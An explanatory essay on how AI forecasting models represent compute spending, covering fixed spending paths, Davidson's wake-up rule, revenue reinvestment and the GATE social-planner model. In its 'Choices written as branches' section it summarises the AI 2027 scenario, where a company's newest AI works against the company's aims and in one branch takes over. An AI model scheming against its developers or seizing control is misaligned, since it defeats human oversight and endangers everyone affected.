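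The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. It also assumes that the compute a dollar buys keeps increasing as it did from 2018 to 2025. The resulting path stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then flattens. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

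A slowdown in compute growth delays demanding milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. An AI model can complete longer tasks at 50 percent reliability than at 80 percent, so before the slowdown it gets closer to completing month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability than at 80 percent.

The delays would be longer if extra compute helps less at larger scales, and the biggest Llama and Qwen models show some signs of this. In a version that allows for it, the delay to one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven. A modest adjustment to the curve changes the result this much, which is a good reason to treat the exact dates with caution.

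In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add human researchers. They replace experiment compute with a combination of experiment compute, E, and labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The paper sets α at 0.67, so a one percent increase in researchers helps algorithmic progress about twice as much as a one percent increase in experiment compute. It also assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If staff keeps growing at that rate while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. Labour makes little difference here despite its large weight in the equation, because compute has been growing much faster and also has a direct effect through training. If hiring slows along with compute, the fall is again close to 50 percent. The paper considers this joint slowdown plausible because the same investment pays for both.

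A more basic difficulty with the historical evidence is that when compute and the time horizon both grow steadily, the date predicts the horizon about as well as compute does. Nagy and colleagues found a similar problem in 2013 when they compared ways of predicting the costs of 62 technologies. Forecasts based on time did almost as well as those based on cumulative production, because production usually grew exponentially too. Production's slight advantage gives some support to modelling inputs. But the two kinds of forecast diverge clearly only after growth departs from its steady trend, and for AI the predicted departure hasn't happened yet.

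The starting trend has also sped up, with the AI Futures Project putting the more recent doubling time of the time horizon at about four months. At that pace, both the trend forecast and the slowdown forecast would reach one-month tasks sooner, and more of the progress would come before 2028. This would change the forecast dates of 2029 and 2033 more than the relative effect of a slowdown.

### Choices written as branches

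*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain month by month. In the *Compute Forecast* behind the scenario, the world's AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5, so the company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. This growth in share works for a forecast that ends in 2027, but a company that started with a fifth of the world's AI compute would have all of it after four years.

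In the scenario, the leading company uses about 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data with AI, 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers, and the remaining 35 to 40 percent for everything else. By the end of 2027, 6 percent of the compute runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. A decision about compute in this scenario is therefore also a decision about staff. Raising the AI researchers' share to 12 percent would provide two million of them at the same speed, but the author would have to take chips from experiments or another use.

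In the *Compute Forecast*, the company's revenue and costs both grow about threefold a year. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than its compute bill. Smooth growth paths for both can approximate the trend over several years but still misstate how much money a developer has when it makes a particular decision.

The story splits into two branches late in 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that its newest AI is working against the company's aims. In one branch, the company keeps using the AI to protect its lead over China, and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, the company restricts the AI, brings in outside researchers and trains new models whose reasoning people can follow. The branches show what might follow from each decision, but the model doesn't determine which one the company makes.

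The slowdown branch changes OpenBrain's compute as well as its safety effort. The American government transfers most of the compute of rival American companies to OpenBrain, so the company can slow down more without losing its lead over China. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the better outcome comes from the safety work and how much from the extra compute. Separating the two would require a third branch in which OpenBrain does the same safety work with its original compute.

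Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sets the safety effort at several levels in his 2025 essay on Plans A to D. The plans differ in how much political will exists to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that slows development for perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government helps its companies build a lead, which leaves one to three years for safety. Plan C relies on a leading company that is willing to use much of its lead of several months for safety. In Plan D, the company's leaders don't take the danger very seriously, and at most a few dozen people inside the company work on it.

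Greenblatt measures effort in time and people, whereas Gan's model uses shares of compute. To combine them, a modeller would need to decide how many chips the small team in Plan D can use, or how fast research continues during Plan A's slowdown. The plans are useful for deciding which safety work to prepare, since a method that takes three years is of little use to a company with a four-month lead. They don't include what would move a company from Plan D to Plan C, or whether a company following Plan C would stop when its lead began to shrink.

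The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The name "Plan A" makes clear that the project chose the level of effort. Readers can still mistake such a choice for a prediction, especially when the story is detailed and its events follow sensibly from the choice.

### How far a fixed path can be trusted

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker provide a web tool that converts a reader's own compute path, in dollars or in calculations, into a time horizon. Someone who thinks OpenAI will miss its spending projections can test that belief without first building a theory of the company. A fixed path also lets an author change compute alone, so that any difference in the result comes from compute.

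Over a year or two, fixing the path may also be more accurate than deriving it from a theory of the company's choices. A modeller can read Anthropic's purchase commitments, but would have to guess how the company weighs profit against staying at the frontier.

Fixing a path in advance is a problem when the forecast events would change the conditions the path depends on. In the AI Futures Model, AI can become superhuman at research without leading anyone to build more chip factories. The model gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years, which Lifland raises to 60 percent by judgment. His main reasons include the model's omission of AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His correction may well be right, but he makes it outside the equations, so a reader can't see how it would change if chips became scarcer or investors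 more cautious.

A fixed path is also a poor guide to policy because it doesn't show how developers are likely to respond. If a government taxes large training runs, an author can draw a lower compute path and calculate the delay, but must guess the size of the reduction. A developer might cut its training runs, move the compute to experiments, or pay the tax and continue as before, and each response would affect progress and safety differently.

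Even Epoch AI's argument for a bend in the path depends on investors deciding one step at a time. An author can replace those decisions with a single curve based on the returns investors expect. If returns turn out much higher or lower than expected, investors will change their plans, and the author will have to redraw the curve by hand.

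## Spending that follows a rule

Under a spending rule, developers' spending depends on something the model calculates, such as how capable AI has become or how much revenue it earns. If better algorithms arrive two years early, developers spend sooner, and the extra chips speed up progress further. The modeller still has to choose which quantity spending responds to, and how strongly.

### The wake-up rule

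In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) uses the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably put it to work within a year and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does the task. He estimates that AI able to automate 20 percent of tasks could add about 10 trillion dollars a year to the world economy. Davidson calls this transition takeoff, whereas the takeoff period in Gan's model begins when AI fully automates coding.

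In the model, the tasks AI can do depend on the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means how efficient the algorithms are. Davidson's best guess is that doing all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The transition lasts roughly as long as the three quantities together take to grow by that factor.

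The spending rule determines how fast investment in each of them grows. Davidson expects companies and governments to invest much more once they "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic potential, and he assumes this happens when AI could automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. By the same calculation that gave the 10 trillion dollars, AI at that level could add about 3 trillion dollars a year.

For hardware, Davidson fits an equation to past data:

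growth of calculations per dollar = 5 × growth of cumulative research spending

Labour and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4 percent a year before wake-up and 17 percent after. Davidson based the higher figure on past growth in research budgets, including American defence and space research after the Second World War. Faster growth in spending takes a long time to affect hardware because the equation uses the total of all past spending. He calculates that this total is growing by 5 percent a year at wake-up and that its growth rate takes about eight years to reach 10 percent.

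Software has the same kind of equation, with a multiplier of 1.25. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, 1.6 million people work on software research in 2022, and their number grows by 20 percent a year before wake-up and 25 percent after it. Four years after wake-up, the workforce is only about 22 percent larger than it would have been at the earlier growth rate.

Wake-up has a much bigger immediate effect on training runs. Davidson divides spending on the largest run into two parts:

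dollars on the largest run = world spending on AI chips × share of chips used for that run

He expects world spending on AI chips to double about every three years, based on recent growth in chip sales, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he also says the largest run's share of chips triples each year after wake-up. However, he gives the growth rate as 72 percent, which is only a doubling under his convention of continuous compounding. A doubling fits his other results better, since effective compute in his simple calculation grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising and 2.5-fold once the share stops rising.

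The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run stops rising at around a tenth, a few years after wake-up. Spending on that run also has a ceiling of about 1 percent of world GDP, but in most simulations AI can automate everything before spending reaches it. Spending on hardware research has a ceiling of 1 percent of world GDP too.

Training runs then affect later investment through automation. A simplified version of the model's equation for software research is:

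research input = L^(1−f) × K^f

L is the number of human researchers, K is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. When AI does half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in K raises research input tenfold. When it does 90 percent of them, the same increase raises research input about 63-fold. The full model includes tighter bottlenecks, so abundant AI compensates less for scarce human work. Wake-up increases K because the share of the world's AI compute that runs AI researchers then rises quickly, to about 10 percent in the full report and 20 percent in the summary.

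Automation also makes the world economy grow faster, and training budgets grow faster with it. If annual GDP growth rises from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest run also grows 4 percentage points faster. Bigger runs then let AI automate more tasks, which speeds up research and GDP growth again.

### How much the rule affects the transition

Davidson builds up his estimate of the transition in stages.

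| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with rising human investment only | 8 |
| Full model with rising human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation added | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The last figure is 2.9 years before rounding. A tenth of the simulations take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the median on the model's website as 3.6 years.

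To see which inputs matter most, Davidson varied each parameter from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute needed to automate everything mattered most, followed by the size of the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation. The wake-up threshold and the growth rates of spending are not among the seven parameters he lists as most important, which is some evidence that the median doesn't depend heavily on them, at least within the ranges he tried. But Epoch AI, which coded the model and ran the simulations, describes the sensitivity analysis as "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

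The eight-year calculation helps explain why the growth rates matter so little. In it, the rising share of chips supplies a factor of 10, and everything else together grows 2.5-fold a year, which supplies the remaining factor of 1,000 in about seven and a half years. If world spending on AI chips grew half as fast, the transition would take only about a year longer, because better hardware and software would still provide most of the growth.

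The trigger is harder to assess because it affects both when the transition starts and how long it lasts. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI reaches 6 percent with about a twentieth of the effective compute it needs for 20 percent. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, wake-up comes about two years before the transition begins. A lower threshold would bring wake-up forward, so more of the increase in the share of chips would happen before the transition. The same simple calculation would give a transition of 10 years if the share had stopped rising by then, and less than 6 if it kept rising throughout. An earlier wake-up could therefore bring full automation forward but make the transition longer. However, hardware research would also have had more time to speed up before the transition began, which would tend to shorten it.

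The spending rule matters more for very fast transitions than for the median one. Davidson finds that transitions of less than a year mostly happen when the compute gap is small and the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap by moving more chips into one run. Partly for this reason, the median transition falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years when he lowers the median compute needed for full automation by a factor of 100,000.

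Davidson also compares his dates with those from Cotra's framework. His training budgets keep doubling every three years after hers have slowed to the growth rate of the economy. With the same compute requirements, this faster growth brings full automation forward by about two years, and the effects of early AI on research and GDP bring it forward by about six.

### Objections to the trigger

A critic who examined the model's code found that the date of wake-up depends on assumptions about much harder tasks. The user enters the compute needed to automate all tasks and the gap between the requirements for 20 and 100 percent of tasks, and the code uses the same gap to space out the tasks below 20 percent. Suppose a user decides that automating everything takes 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson's best guess, but leaves the 20 percent requirement unchanged. The wider gap also spreads out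 the easier tasks, so the compute needed for 6 percent falls to about a tenth. Wake-up and the investment boom then come about two and a half years earlier, even though the user has only become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks and has changed no assumptions about investors.

The critic rewrote the code to remove this link, and in the same scenario the transition took 11 years instead of 8.6. The new code also raised the compute needed to automate half of all tasks, so the timing of wake-up explains only part of the difference. Davidson, who commented on the review, argued that if tasks are bunched above 20 percent, they are probably bunched below it too. That is a reasonable argument for some link, but it doesn't settle how strong it should be.

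The critic's broader objection was that the model's results are evidence about the world only if its equations resemble what happens there. In one of the critic's examples, AI automates the easy tasks, then runs short of good data for the harder ones, and investors pull back. The wake-up rule can't represent this because it has no condition under which investors lose interest.

Davidson had already listed among the model's limitations that it doesn't model the incentives to invest in training runs and research, and that it relies on "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after wake-up. The extra money could come from reinvested revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, but he models neither. When a reader asked about profits, he called this a significant weakness. He suggested that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs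 much above $5 billion, even after many people had woken up. Epoch AI later built *GATE*, which derives investment from an objective.

It is also difficult to tell whether wake-up has happened. The threshold depends on what AI could automate, which is much harder to observe than what companies use it for. Forecasters expected the largest American technology firms to double their capital spending in 2026, far faster than the three-year doubling Davidson assumes for AI chips after wake-up. AI may have passed the 6 percent threshold without much effect on GDP so far. Alternatively, investors may have responded to what they expect AI to do later, in which case the level of automation was the wrong trigger.

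### Reinvested revenue

A rule that ties spending to revenue doesn't require choosing a threshold. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, output (the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one developer) pays for both data and compute. The model has no date or level of capability at which investors change their behaviour, so spending responds to every improvement.

The condition for progress to accelerate uses seven elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one percent.

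| Symbol | When this rises by one percent | This rises by the given percentage |
|---|---|---|
| a | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capabilities |
| t | Training compute | AI capabilities |
| d | Data | AI capabilities |
| y | AI capabilities | Output or revenue |
| c | AI capabilities | Speed of algorithmic progress |
| x | Experiment compute | Speed of algorithmic progress |
| k | Compute running AI researchers | Speed of algorithmic progress |

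β again measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With human labour held constant, progress accelerates if

(a × c)/β + y × (t + d) + a × y × (x + k)/β > 1

The first term is the core loop between better algorithms and more capable AI. The second covers revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third covers revenue spent on experiments and on running AI researchers. If AI had no effect on revenue, y would be zero and only the core loop would remain. If revenue responded strongly enough, the second term could exceed one by itself, and progress would accelerate even if AI never helped with research.

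The condition assumes that compute and data accumulation rises one-for-one with output, as it would if a developer always reinvested the same share of its revenue. If compute responded only half as strongly, the second and third terms would be smaller, and progress would accelerate only if other responses were stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the core loop, partly because they expect the wider economic loops to be slower. They measure capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so *a* is 6.5 on this scale. They set the long-run return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold of about 15 percent more research effort per index point.

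Their estimate of 9 percent comes from comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is probably too high. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Multiplying 9 percent by 6.5 puts the core loop at just under 0.6, which is too weak to make progress accelerate.

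This result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. Using that figure instead of threefold raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, slightly below the estimate of 9 percent. The return to research would be lower and the threshold higher if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year. It may be, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

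The finding that the loop is too weak also leaves out the effect of reinvested revenue, because the elasticities for the economic loops have not yet been estimated. The core loop is just under 0.6, so the other two terms would need to contribute a little over 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training compute and algorithmic efficiency raise capabilities equally, so t is also 6.5. As a rough estimate that ignores data and the third term, each extra index point would then have to raise revenue by between 6 and 7 percent. Revenue would have to nearly triple over the 16 points between the two Claude models.

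An increase of that size is plausible for a single developer. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although better models were only one cause. Anthropic also had more compute to serve customers, and it may have won some customers from competitors, which would not raise the industry's total revenue.

The assumption that compute keeps pace with revenue is weaker. Over the same year, Anthropic's spending on compute rose less than fourfold, partly because it orders most of its compute at least a year ahead. A single developer can buy more chips without moving their price much, but if every developer reinvests its revenue at once, they compete for the same chips and power, and each dollar buys less. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that productivity won't grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.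 Unlike Davidson's rule, theirs doesn't cap spending.

Current revenue isn't most developers' main source of money either. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets come largely from investors, who are paying for expected future revenue. Spending could therefore rise because a model looks promising, before it has earned anything, or fall because a model disappoints, even while revenue is still growing. Cunningham and colleagues would like data on how the cost of raising money changes with a developer's capabilities, which would help a modeller replace the one-for-one rule with a response estimated from data.

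### When the policy changes

A spending rule can work well as long as companies keep making decisions in roughly the same way. It handles surprises in algorithmic progress more sensibly than a fixed path does, because faster progress leads to more investment. It also makes the modeller's judgment easy to find and change. A reader who thinks investors will respond at 2 percent automation instead of 6 can enter that number on the Full Takeoff Model's website and see the result.

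A new policy can change the relationship behind the rule. If a government banned AI from most paid work but let companies keep training it, the training budget in the Full Takeoff Model would still surge at the 6 percent threshold, because wake-up depends on what AI could do. But the ban would have removed most of the revenue that attracted investors. The modeller could raise the threshold or lower the growth rates, but would have to guess by how much.

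Under the reinvestment rule, compute would at least change in the right direction, because the ban would reduce revenue, but the size of the change would depend on the assumption that developers keep reinvesting the same share of revenue. A developer that expected the ban to end in a year might borrow money and keep buying chips, while one that expected it to last might stop ordering them even with revenue to spend.

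## Spending chosen by an optimiser

An optimiser that expected a permanent ban on AI in most paid work would cut its chip orders before the ban began, because the chips would no longer earn back their cost. In *GATE* (March 2025), the optimiser is a social planner who runs the whole world economy and knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task.

### What the planner chooses

The planner tries to make people's consumption, added up over all future years, as valuable as possible:

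welfare = sum over years t of e^(−(β−n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and n is population growth. The parameter η (1.45 by default) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37 percent as much to people whose consumption has doubled.

Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, compute hardware, research on better hardware, research on better software, and other capital such as factories. Research has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling the software research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10 percent. But a better algorithm improves every chip in use, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips that companies buy afterwards.

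The planner also divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training increases the size of the largest training run, which lets AI do more kinds of task. Running AI provides "digital workers", which do the automated tasks alongside people. Extra running compute can partly make up for a smaller training run. By default, a model with a tenth of the training compute a task requires can still do the task, but it needs 100 times as much compute to run. Training a bigger model first is therefore worthwhile if the planner expects to use it on a large scale.

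Automation raises output partly because people can move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. Suppose AI could do 30 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts. Everyone would work on the other 70 percent, and under the default settings total labour input in the economy would be about 2.5 times its level without AI. If AI could do 50 percent of tasks, it would be almost 6 times that level. These are upper limits, since digital workers need compute, but they show why automation matters to the planner long before it is complete.

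The planner can't buy unlimited chips at the normal price. Chip factories take about two years to build, so *GATE* adds an adjustment cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. With the default settings,

spending on compute = V × ((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / 8

V is the value of the existing stock of compute at normal prices, and g is the amount the planner adds in a year as a share of that stock.

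| Compute added in a year | Average price, as a multiple of normal | Price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the stock | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 percent | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 27 |

Ignoring wear, adding 50 percent in each of two years costs about a quarter as much as making the same total increase in one year. Other capital also has an adjustment cost, but it is much smaller. Adding 50 percent to that capital costs 1.25 times the normal price.

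Because this year's investment changes what is worth doing in every later year, the planner has to choose the whole path at once. It has five free choices a year over 160 years, so a plan consists of 800 numbers. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly changes the numbers in whichever direction raises welfare, until further changes make almost no difference. This method can settle on a plan that isn't the best one, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists.

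### Why the planner spends early

In the best plan, the last unit of compute that the planner buys this year costs exactly as much as its future benefits are worth. If the benefits were worth more, the planner would buy another unit. Economists call this a first-order condition, and a simplified version is:

m = sum over future years s of e^(−βs) × (c₀/c_s)^η × b_s

The left side, m, is the price of the last unit, including the adjustment cost. b_s, on the right, is the extra output that the unit makes possible s years from now. The other two terms convert that output into today's value, first by discounting it and then by allowing for how much richer people will be. If the planner learns in 2025 that AI will automate many tasks in 2030, b rises for 2030 and later. The right side is then larger than the left, so the planner buys more compute until the rising price makes the two sides equal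 again.

The planner has reasons to invest in 2025 rather than wait until 2029. Compute used for training in 2025 counts permanently towards the largest run, and algorithms that researchers discover that year improve all later compute. Adjustment costs also favour an early start, since gradual expansion is cheaper and a larger stock makes the next expansion easier. If the planner only wanted compute to run digital workers, it would have little reason to buy so early. Compute wears out by 30 percent a year in the model, so only about a fifth of hardware bought in 2025 would be left in 2030, and newer chips would be better.

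With the default settings, the largest training run has to grow a few hundred-fold before AI can do more than the 10 percent of tasks it starts with. Until then, most of the spending earns very little. The planner still spends because its optimisation takes later gains into account, whereas investors under Davidson's wake-up rule wait until AI reaches a threshold.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, their follow-up to the model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate that workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. As a rough illustration, suppose full automation is ten years away and would add 50 trillion dollars a year to output. Bringing it forward by one year gains 50 trillion dollars, worth about 30 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate. If consumption per person doubles in the meantime, the gain falls to about 11 trillion,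 because extra money is worth less to people who are already better off. Expected growth therefore limits investment as well as encouraging it. The planner requires a return of about 9 percent if consumption per person grows by 3 percent a year, and 34 percent if it grows by 20 percent.

### A recommendation of 25 trillion dollars

In the default run, the planner spends 25 trillion dollars on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. The March announcement of *GATE* gave 20 percent, or nearly 20 trillion dollars.

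The five largest American technology firms spent 381 billion dollars on capital expenditure that year, and Wachter and Wachter count another 38 billion at xAI and four smaller data-centre companies. The planner's budget is about 60 times the combined total. That total excludes research, but the budget is still nearly 50 times as large after adding the roughly 105 billion dollars a year that *GATE* assumes for hardware and software research. Adjustment costs probably account for much of the planner's budget. A planner who doubles the stock of compute in a year pays ten times the normal price, so nine tenths of the money goes on overcoming bottlenecks.

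Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less. Developers may capture only a small part of the benefits of their research. Investors may doubt that AI will automate most work, or expect governments to restrict its use or tax its profits heavily. Automating physical work may cost more than the model assumes, because it requires robots. Investors may also be too attached to the status quo, or reluctant to deviate from what others do. Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation matters most, but they regard the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

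That evidence is weak. The same run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner's 25 trillion dollar budget is based on growth of this kind, so anyone who rejects the growth forecast has good reason to reject the budget too. Epoch AI recommends using the model for broad patterns and describes its numerical predictions as much less reliable. Two such patterns are that investment rises well before AI produces much and that growth speeds up long before full automation. In the default run, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires 50 to 70 percent automation.

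### Two reasons to invest less

*GATE* includes two optional features that make the planner more cautious. The first represents research benefits that investors don't capture. When a developer publishes a better training method, its competitors can use it too, so the developer has less reason to pay for the research. With this feature on, the planner counts each dollar of research spending as a fraction of a dollar, an eighth by default. It plans spending for all future years on that assumption and never revises the plan, even though research works better than assumed.

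When Potlogea and Ho tried this feature with a fraction of one tenth, investment in 2025 barely changed. The equations suggest that this is partly because research has steeply diminishing returns. Cutting a research budget to a tenth slows progress by only about 28 percent, so the planner underestimates the speed of progress by at most that much. The feature also applies only to research and does not change the benefits of buying chips.

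The second feature makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner considers several possible relationships between compute and automation, which are identical at first. In one, AI eventually automates every task, and in the others automation stops at some lower level. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50 percent probability to AI never automating more than 30 percent of tasks. The planner can find out whether that limit is real only by training a model large enough to go past 30 percent, so it has some reason to keep investing. With both features included, AI investment in 2025 falls from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That is still around 16 trillion dollars, or about 40 times what companies spent.

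Potlogea and Ho give growth results only with a third feature also turned on, which stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three features on, the economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth still passes 30 percent a year around full automation. It is unclear how much of the slowdown comes from lower investment, because stopping workers from moving would reduce growth even if investment stayed the same.

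### A planner is not a developer

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. He particularly valued its distinction between software and hardware progress. He was less satisfied with how it combines people and AI. The model assumes that the degree to which they complement each other stays constant, but an AI that now helps experienced staff may later replace or supervise them. He thought such a change could significantly alter the predictions.

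Golub also questioned the model's trade-off between training and running. The model assumes that a larger training run makes complex tasks cheaper to run, yet developers usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest AI models. Both can be true if a large AI model solves a problem in fewer steps, and Golub wanted this made explicit. If larger training runs don't save much when tasks are run later, the planner has less reason to allocate compute to them.

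His review also helps to explain when a planner could be a useful stand-in for real companies. Profit-seeking firms would make the same investments as the planner if research had no spillovers and people could trade every relevant good and risk, but frontier AI is far from meeting those conditions.

A developer counts only the profit it keeps, whereas the planner counts all the extra output. A developer must also offer investors the return they demand. Wachter and Wachter assume this is 15 percent a year after inflation for AI investment, well above the 9 percent the planner requires when consumption grows at 3 percent. Suppose a planner doubles the stock of compute in a year, paying 27 times the normal price for the last unit, and the benefits arrive ten years later. To a company that keeps a tenth of those benefits and needs a 15 percent return, the last unit would be worth only about 1.7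 times the normal price. The company would expand its compute by only about 10 percent and spend nearly 80 times less than the planner. The one-tenth share is arbitrary, but private profit could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between the planner's budget and actual spending. The research feature leaves out the benefits of compute that go to customers and everyone else, so it can't show this effect.

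Financing also limits what a developer can spend. The planner can move a quarter of the world's output out of consumption without persuading anyone, but a developer has to convince lenders and shareholders, and it can go bankrupt while waiting for profits that would eventually have come.

Competition between developers could make spending higher or lower than the planner's. The planner trains one frontier model and copies it as needed, whereas five competing developers may each pay for a training run of similar size. Golub notes that firms may also invest too much if they expect the winner to gain a monopoly. However, a developer with market power may run fewer digital workers to keep the price high, and so need less compute. *GATE* leaves all of this out, along with prices, wages and interest rates.

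The planner's five uses of output also leave out safety research, and no amount of AI can cause a catastrophe in the model, so the planner would gain nothing by slowing down. Golub points out that AI could cause harm through biological hazards, political instability or loss of control over weapons, and that most of this harm would fall on people other than the developers. He therefore doubts that the world does too little AI research. In the first-order condition, such harm would reduce b and could make the planner want less compute than developers buy. The model can't show whether developers invest too much or too little unless it includes these harms.

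### Buying compute before demand is known

Even if a modeller replaced the planner with a profit-seeking company, assuming perfect foresight would still be a problem. A developer orders most of its compute a year or more ahead, without knowing how many customers will want it. Economists call the simplest version of this decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will want one.

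Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 and earns r if a customer uses it. An unused unit earns nothing, and the company can't buy more later. If the company has already bought q units, the next one earns r only when demand turns out to be greater than q. The company should therefore keep buying until

r × (chance that demand exceeds q) = 1

If a used unit earns 2, the company should buy up to the median of demand, where the chance of using the next unit has fallen to a half. If a used unit earns 4, the company should buy up to the 75th percentile, where the chance has fallen to a quarter. When demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, the company buys 50 units in the first case and 75 in the second.

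The company that earns 4 per unit will have idle compute three times out of four. This is still its best choice, because a missed sale costs it 3 in lost profit, while an idle unit costs it only 1. Greater uncertainty about demand can also lead it to buy more. If the range of possible demand widens around the same median, the 75th percentile moves up and the company's purchases rise with it, while a company that earns 2 per unit buys the same amount as before.

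A second use for idle compute makes large orders less risky. If a unit that earns 2 from customers is worth 0.5 in research when no customer wants it, the company should buy up to the 67th percentile of demand instead of the median. A short-term market has the opposite effect, because it makes running short less costly. If the company that earns 4 per unit can buy extra compute later at a price of 3, it should order only up to the 67th percentile in advance.

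The rule's answer can change a lot in a year, as Anthropic's accounts show. In the first half of 2025 the company earned about 1.1 dollars for each dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers, and a year later it earned nearly 7. Applied mechanically, the rule gives the 12th percentile of demand in the first case and the 86th in the second. These averages are only a rough guide, partly because the company presumably expected its margins to improve. But Anthropic placed many of its orders for 2026 when margins were thin, so its later shortage of compute doesn't show that it ordered irrationally.

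The rule is also based only on average profit. The company that buys 75 units loses money whenever demand is below about 19, which happens nearly one time in five. If demand is only 10, it takes in 40 after spending 75. A company that couldn't survive that loss should buy fewer units than the rule gives.

### From spending back to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter use a first-order condition in the opposite direction, to infer from companies' spending how productive they expect AI to be. In their model, a firm invests until

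α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

K is the AI sector's capital and z is its productivity. The left side is the extra output from one more unit of capital, where α, capital's share of output, is one third. The right side is the cost of holding that unit for a year, which is a required return r of 15 percent plus depreciation δ of 25 percent. If r and δ stay the same, K must rise in proportion to z to keep the two sides equal, so firms that choose to triple their capital must believe that productivity has tripled.

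The five largest American technology firms spent 155 billion dollars on capital expenditure in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace worn-out equipment, which implies a capital stock of 620 billion. They put the firms' investment from 2024 to 2027 at 2,452 billion dollars, and solve for G, the factor by which productivity has risen:

2,452 / 620 = δ + (G − 1) + 3δG

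The terms on the right cover wear in the first year, the expansion, and wear on the larger stock in the next three years. The solution is a factor of about 2.7.

This is a gain for the AI sector, which produces only about 3 percent of output in the model. On its own, it adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more productivity booms of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance.

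| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25 percent | 5 percent | 441 billion dollars |
| Transformative | One | 50 percent | 20 percent | 1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25 percent | 58 percent | 3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter infer only the size of a boom from the investment data. They chose the 50 percent chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and the larger GDP figures depend heavily on that choice. Even in the singularity scenario, annual investment is about an eighth of the planner's optimal spending for 2025 in *GATE*.

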